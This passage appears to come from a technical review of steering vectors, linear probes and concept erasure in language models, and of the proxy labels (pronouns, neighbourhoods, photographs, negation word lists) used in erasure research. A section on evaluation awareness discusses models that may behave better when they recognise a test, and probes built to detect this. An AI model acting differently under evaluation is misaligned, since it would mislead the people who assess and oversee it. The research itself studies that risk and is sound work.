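A model can give different answers to closely matched texts. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* studies models that fail to recognise contradictions. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, got none of 4,957 contradictions right because it almost always answered "entailment". For example, it accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob".

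The steering vector still included the answer, even though the two groups had matching content. Both consisted of contradictions, 100 that the model got right with worked examples in the prompt and 100 that it got wrong, but the first group ended with the answer "contradiction" and the second with "entailment".

Adding the vector only on the types of problem that the model failed raised accuracy to 100%. The researchers then ran a test they call cross-rule transfer, which adds the vector on related problems that the model already solves. These answers should stay correct if the vector repaired the model's reasoning, but accuracy on 500 entailment problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them. A vector from principal component analysis reduced accuracy to 44.2%. On MultiNLI, which contains more natural sentences, a vector built from the model's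 failures on that dataset reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

Other tests also suggest that the vector mainly changed the answer word. Raising the score of that word directly had the same effect on accuracy. Adding the vector only where the model writes its answer gave the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning gave none. Even a vector computed after shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels turned the answers into "contradiction". Two random groups probably differ most in whatever varies most, which here is the answer. Scaling the vector to a fixed length then hides how small that difference was.

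### Directions for recognising a test

Similar doubts affect research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Tests would be misleading if a model behaved better during them, so researchers look for a direction in the model's representations that separates tests from ordinary use, and some want to remove it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, cites an experiment in which removing such a direction suppressed evaluation-aware behaviour in a model trained to show it.

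The usual contrast set compares benchmark questions with real user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so a probe could learn the format instead of whether the prompt is a test. Devbunova tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four groups of prompts. She trained the standard probe on benchmark questions and user requests of matched length, and a balanced probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

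| Prompts | Intended class | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified the prompts almost entirely by format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language does not explain the result. The balanced probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it might have learned to recognise the sources, such as the style of one dialogue dataset, rather than what makes a prompt a test. Devbunova also notes that the study covers only one model and only linear probes, and that some groups are stand-ins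 for what she wanted to test.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task identical and changed only the wording around it. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then paired each of the first with each of the second to make 36 contrast sets. He computed a difference-of-means direction from each set in each of ten language models.

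Two directions computed with the same wording on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions computed with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. The task text is the same on both sides of each contrast, so most of its effect cancels and mainly the effect of the wording is left. A single task gave almost the same direction as the full set, so adding tasks does little except make the estimate of that wording's effect more precise.

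Noël also measured how reliably a score from such a direction ranks the models. His coefficient runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that different wordings and tasks would always give the same ranking. With one wording, it was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Changing only the wording for ordinary use could make the score rise with model size (a correlation of 0.94) or fall with it (−0.82), though each correlation comes from just four models.

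Part of this instability comes from how Noël designed the prompts. When he analysed an earlier study's contrast sets, whose items vary in wording, a single item gave a direction with a cosine of 0.138, while the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931. Adding items to such a set does help, because each one adds a new wording.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is a more favourable case. Its direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task as a test and as ordinary use, matched in style, length and topic. The researchers tested the direction on four separate datasets and consider it unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes many differences within the pairs, but Noël's results suggest that the direction may still depend on their wording. Two of the test datasets, WildChat (user conversations) and GSM8K (a mathematics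 benchmark), also differ in format, so telling them apart would not rule out Devbunova's explanation.

### From adding a direction to removing it

A contaminated direction causes related problems whether it is added or deleted. Adding v = (1, 1.2) from the formality example makes texts more political as well as more formal. Deleting v removes some information about politics and leaves some about formality. On new texts where politics is equally common in formal and informal writing, deletion would leave the averages of formal and informal texts 77% as far apart as before, and the averages of political and nonpolitical texts 64% as far apart.

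Success at steering, however, is weak evidence that erasing the same direction would remove the concept completely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared steering vectors for Llama 2 7B, built from seven types of prompt, on 36 datasets of model behaviour. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. If several directions can each produce a behaviour when added, deleting one of them may leave the others, just as deleting MLR's gender direction left gender almost fully predictable. An eraser therefore needs to be tested for leakage with new probes, ideally on texts whose wording and topics differ from those of the contrast set.

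Steering depends on the vector's size and sign, but deleting its direction does not, so a weak or reversed steering effect is not evidence that deletion would do little damage. Steering also adds the same vector to every text's representation, whereas deletion changes each representation in proportion to its position along the direction.

Like JSE, corrections designed for steering conflict with linear guardedness. When Xenos and colleagues remove the topic from a difference of means, deleting the corrected vector leaves the two groups with different means. This suits the causal reading if the correction removed only the topic, but a user who wants the predictive reading would have to delete the uncorrected direction.

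## What common concept labels record, compared with the concept intended

Like the prompts in a contrast set, labels can miss the intended concept because of how people produced them. Research on erasure relies heavily on four labels that researchers inferred from something easier to collect. They inferred gender in the web biographies from a pronoun, race in tweets from a neighbourhood, author gender in tweets from a photograph, and negation in MultiNLI from a list of four words.

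### Gender from a pronoun

De-Arteaga and colleagues found biographies by searching for lines that open with a name-like pair of capitalised words and a phrase such as "is a nurse", then inferred gender from the pronouns. They reasoned that the pronouns are likely to match how the subject identifies, because people usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person or have someone who knows them do it. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure who wrote the texts. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), which uses the same biographies, more cautiously describes the label as a proxy for self-identified gender, which nobody had collected.

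The label leaves out anyone whose biography uses neither *he* nor *she*. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it. The dataset also omits biographies written in the first person, and its subjects differ demographically from the workforce as a whole.

The pronoun that supplies the label is also in the text that the network reads, which helps explain why a probe on BERT predicts the label with 99.1% accuracy. The probe only has to detect a word. But the label covaries with much more than pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and eleven pronouns and titles, then trained gender classifiers on 42,000 biographies, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. The classifiers still reached 65.5% accuracy with word counts and 68.2% with a neural network. Occupation cannot explain this, because every occupation had equal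 numbers of women and men. The researchers suggest that women and men may describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. An eraser fitted to the pronoun label therefore removes a mixture of pronouns, names, family words, specialities and habits of self-description, each in proportion to how much it differs on average between the two groups.

### Race from a neighbourhood and a vocabulary

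The "race" label in the Twitter data began as a way to find tweets in a dialect, African-American English. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started with 16 billion messages from 2013 and kept the 90 million whose coordinates fell within a census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then dropped retweets, messages with links, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. They assigned each user the average racial make-up of the areas the user had tweeted from, and called these figures a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

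A statistical model then learned four vocabularies, one for each census category (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), and estimated how many of a tweet's words came from each. The probability that a word comes from vocabulary k depends on how typical the word is of that vocabulary, multiplied by

(Nₘₖ + 10πₖ)/(Nₘ + 10),

where Nₘ is the number of other words in the tweet, Nₘₖ is how many of them come from vocabulary k, and πₖ is the census share for the user. The neighbourhood thus counts as ten extra words, and the average tweet in one of their samples had 9.4. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which uses the same data, confirms that a tweet can score as African-American because of its author's neighbourhood or because of its words.

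Blodgett and colleagues note that not all African-Americans speak the dialect, and not all its speakers are African-American. A Black author who writes Standard English in a mostly white suburb will probably get the "white" label. The data also include only people who share their location. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) found demographic confounds in such data and left it to future work to measure how well the data represent people of different races and incomes. The "Asian" vocabulary mostly collected foreign words, and its use by each user had a correlation of only 0.29 with the census share, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three vocabularies.

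Elazar and Goldberg introduced this data to research on concept removal. They kept tweets whose dialect the model predicted with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as proxies for Black and white authors. They noted that the labels were closely tied to language because of how they were made. Kumar and colleagues later used the same setup. An eraser fitted to these labels removes spellings such as *iont* for "I don't" and constructions such as "I be tripping", which is about 12 times as common in the African-American tweets as in the white ones. It leaves any sign of race that is equally common in both dialects.

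### Author gender from a photograph

The gender label for tweets comes from a competition in guessing authors' traits. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues describe the labeling in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*. Annotators looked for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a Twitter account. They worked out each person's age, often from the year they started a degree, and then inferred gender from the photograph and name. Two people did this independently, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded anyone whose gender or education was unclear.

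The label therefore records how a person looked to the annotators. It leaves out people whose name and photograph gave mixed signals, and people without a LinkedIn profile. Of the 428 English-speaking authors, 318 were between 25 and 49 years old and only six were 65 or older.

Each tweet gets its author's gender label, so the 160,000 training tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used contain only about 430 independent examples of gender. The difference between the group averages includes any differences in jobs and hobbies that happen to exist between these roughly 215 women and 215 men. More tweets by the same people would not average out these differences.

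Elazar and Goldberg's results also show how a label's source affects how easily a network can predict it. Networks trained directly on each label predicted race with 83.9% accuracy and gender with 67.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The race label was calculated partly from the words of the tweet, whereas the gender label comes from a photograph that the network never receives.

### Negation from four words

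To build MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one sentence that follows from it, one that might be true, and one that contradicts it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that a simple classifier correctly labeled 53.9% of the examples in one test set without seeing the original sentence, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. To find out why, they ranked words by how strongly each was associated with each label, and found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* were strong signs of contradiction.

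*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) used these four words to divide MultiNLI into groups with and without negation. *Just Train Twice* (2021) adopted the same setup and states that the negation label is positive if any of the four words appears in the second sentence. Kumar and colleagues chose the same words for their negation concept. The words were on the list because they are associated with contradiction, so the label correlates with the task by design. According to the counts in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), about 16% of the contradictions contain one of the four words, compared with 2% of the entailments.

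The four-word rule's most obvious omission is *not*. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate negation with a sentence about a woman who is "not taking money" for her sticks, and the rule would label that sentence as having no negation. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) instead uses 17 words, including *not*, *unable* and *refuse*, but also *only* and *yet*, which many people would not call negations. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) uses a trained detector that also recognises *n't*, prefixes and suffixes as in *impossible* and *careless*, and verbs such as *deny*. By this broader definition, 23% to 30% of sentences in general English contain a negation.

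Suppose each sentence has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the sentence contains one of the four listed words, the second is 1 if it contains any negation, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of the sentences labeled "no negation" contain *not*, which isn't on the list. Sentences with a listed word are then at (1, 1), and the rest average (0, 0.2). An orthogonal projection that deletes the difference, (1, 0.8), leaves one number per sentence, which is 0.16 for sentences with a listed word, 0 for sentences with no negation, and 0.78 for sentences with *not*. The eraser moves sentences with listed words close to sentences with no negation but leaves sentences with *not* far from both. The check on the labels still shows perfect erasure because both labeled groups average 0.16.

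The omission also affects how to interpret Kumar and colleagues' clean classifier for MultiNLI. Its training pairs contained none of the four words, so it was clean with respect to the label, but it could still have learned to treat *not* as a sign of contradiction.

Even a complete list of negations might not match what a user wants to remove. Hossain and colleagues call a negation important if deleting it would change the correct answer. RoBERTa already did worse on such cases. On one question-answering dataset, its macro F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.92 for examples with unimportant negations and 0.67 for those with important ones. A user who objects to a model using *nobody* as a shortcut probably still wants it to classify "nobody came" as contradicting "somebody came".

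### Checking a label as a measurement

Social scientists call an attribute such as socioeconomic status a construct, because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is how well the resulting measurements capture the construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this idea to research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many of the harms discussed in that field result from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

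The framework divides validity into several checks. Content validity means that the measurement covers what the construct includes, convergent validity that it agrees with other measurements of the same construct, and discriminant validity that it stays separate from other constructs. The table uses the evidence in Blodgett and colleagues to apply these checks to the Twitter label, once as a measure of dialect and once as a measure of race.

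| Check | As a measure of dialect | As a measure of race |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Favours 30 of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to the dialect | Misses Black authors who write Standard English and includes other speakers of the dialect |
| Convergent | Three grammatical constructions become more common as the score rises, until the highest scores | Correlation of about 0.8 with the census shares, which the model uses as input |
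| Discriminant | Partly mixed with neighbourhood | Mixed with dialect and neighbourhood |

The correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence because the researchers could raise or lower it by changing how many extra words the neighbourhood counts as. The evidence for dialect is much stronger because the spellings and constructions come from earlier linguistic research.

A label's validity depends partly on its use. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language identification tool classified 13.2% of the African-American tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white ones. They read 300 of the tweets that this tool and two versions of Twitter's own had classified as non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. For someone who wants to fix this problem, dialect is the intended concept and the label is a good one. But if a company promises that its vectors hide an author's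 race, the same label misses part of the intended concept, and a probe trained on that label cannot detect what it misses.

### Factual gender, stereotypes and grammar

"Gender" in a text can refer to a fact about a person, as in *she*, a stereotype about people in a profession, or a grammatical property of nouns in languages such as French and German. The pronoun label for the biographies correlates with both the facts and the stereotypes, so an eraser fitted to it cannot separate the two.

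*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2024) gives a factual score and a stereotype score, like those in the SPLICE tests on Llama models, to each of the 320 professions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had asked crowd workers to rate. Both scores run from −1 for female to 1 for male. A regression then shows how much a language model relies on stereotypes when the factual score stays the same. The method applies a projection to the model's weights, not its representations, in the middle and upper layers, where Limisiewicz and colleagues found the most bias. It reduced bias in LLaMA models on several measures while largely preserving performance on other tasks.

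*Dual Debiasing* (2025) also requires the model to keep its factual gender information. It reports less stereotyping in English and in translation, with the factual cues preserved.

The two scores make the user's intention much clearer, but they are also measurements. The stereotype score averages crowd workers' opinions, and a regression can separate the two scores only through professions where the scores differ.

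Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters describe one possible goal as removing gender bias while preserving "grammatical gender". In their test with professions, the score to preserve reflects the gender that is part of the meaning of words like *waiter*, which linguists would not call grammatical gender. In languages that have grammatical gender, it often doesn't reflect a person's gender. French *table* is feminine, the feminine noun *victime* can refer to a man, and German *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter.

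Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How Does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that nouns for inanimate things lie closer together in word embeddings if they have the same grammatical gender. This happens because the articles and adjectives around a noun change form to agree with its gender. Debiasing methods designed for word embeddings did not remove the effect, but neutralising the gender signals in the surrounding words before training did.

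In a French version of the biography dataset, possessives could not supply the gender label because they agree with the thing owned. *Son livre* means both "his book" and "her book". The label could instead come from *elle*, many job titles, and the endings of adjectives and participles, which show the subject's gender. An eraser fitted to such a label might therefore remove some of the information that a model needs for grammatical agreement. Naowarat and colleagues distinguish linguistic from social gender and say they mean social gender, which they treat as binary to compare their results with earlier ones. In English biographies, pronouns make the two kinds of gender hard to tell apart.

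### Labels without matching examples

Sometimes people have labels but do not know which example each one belongs to. An employer might have staff biographies and, separately, an anonymous survey showing that half of the staff are women. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) presents a method for this situation.

The method, AMSAL, alternates between two steps. One assigns a label to every representation so that labels and representations match as strongly as possible, subject to limits on how often each label may occur. The other uses these labels to find the directions in which representations and labels covary most, as SAL does. When the process ends, AMSAL deletes those directions. Shao and colleagues tested it on the web biographies, on tweets and on a benchmark of four other datasets, and found that it could often remove bias but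 had limits when the attribute was strongly entangled with the task.

The two-coordinate example shows why entanglement is a problem. At κ = 0.9, half of the people are women and half are nurses. If AMSAL assigns the label "woman" to the women, the covariance is (1, 0.8). If it assigns the label to the nurses, the covariance is (0.8, 1). Both vectors have the same length, so the matches are equally strong and the data does not favour the intended one. The tie would break in favour of gender if gendered words varied more than hospital vocabulary, or if the survey's share of women differed clearly from the share of nurses. A correlated task tilts the deleted direction when labels are matched, but it can replace the intended concept altogether when they are not.

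### Hiding an attribute and explaining a model

Hiding an attribute requires the predictive reading, so its proxies must be removed too. A recipient can work out a person's gender from *husband* as well as from *she*. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting pronouns to the curtain that orchestras use in blind auditions. The curtain hides the musicians, but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. The biographies contain many similar clues. After the researchers deleted names and pronouns, their occupation classifier gave more weight to the word *women* in every occupation.

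Somebody who wants to explain a model needs the causal reading and has to leave the proxies alone, because removing them can hurt a classifier that never used the attribute. This difference in purpose explains a disagreement between two of the papers. Elazar and Goldberg count adversarial removal as a failure if a newly trained network can still predict the attribute. In one case, the adversary's accuracy in predicting race had dropped to 49.0%, but a new network reached 56.0%. Kumar and colleagues object that a representation can contain a feature the model doesn't use, so successful prediction does not prove that removal failed. Elazar and Goldberg's test is right for hiding race from people who will receive the vectors, while Kumar and colleagues are right if the question is whether the model's decisions depend on race.

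Hiring falls between these two uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier, when trained on word counts, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons and 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would make the imbalance worse. Removing every proxy might narrow this gap, but it could also remove evidence of a person's speciality, which an employer may legitimately consider. The labels do not show which differences between women and men an employer should be allowed to use.

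One objection to the causal reading is that proxies cannot be separated from the attribute. The male Nancy Lee with an identical career was hypothetical, and a woman's gender may partly shape her career and how she describes herself. A dialect may be even harder to separate from the community that speaks it. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted each word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

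This objection doesn't matter when the goal is to hide an attribute, because everything that predicts the attribute has to be removed anyway. It matters more when the goal is explanation, but a researcher can respond by asking a narrower, testable question. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, swapped the pronouns in biographies and measured how often the predicted occupation changed. It changed for 5.5% of the biographies when the classifier used word counts, 12.2% when it used word embeddings and 4.6% when it was a neural network.

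The reply works only if the researcher concludes from the small percentages that pronouns alone seldom decide the prediction, not that gender seldom matters. Retraining the classifiers on texts without names and pronouns shrank the gaps between how often they recognised women and men, but for some occupations the gaps remained very large. Kumar and colleagues, who recommend training on edited examples as an alternative to erasure, similarly note that the result depends on whether the edits capture every aspect of the concept.
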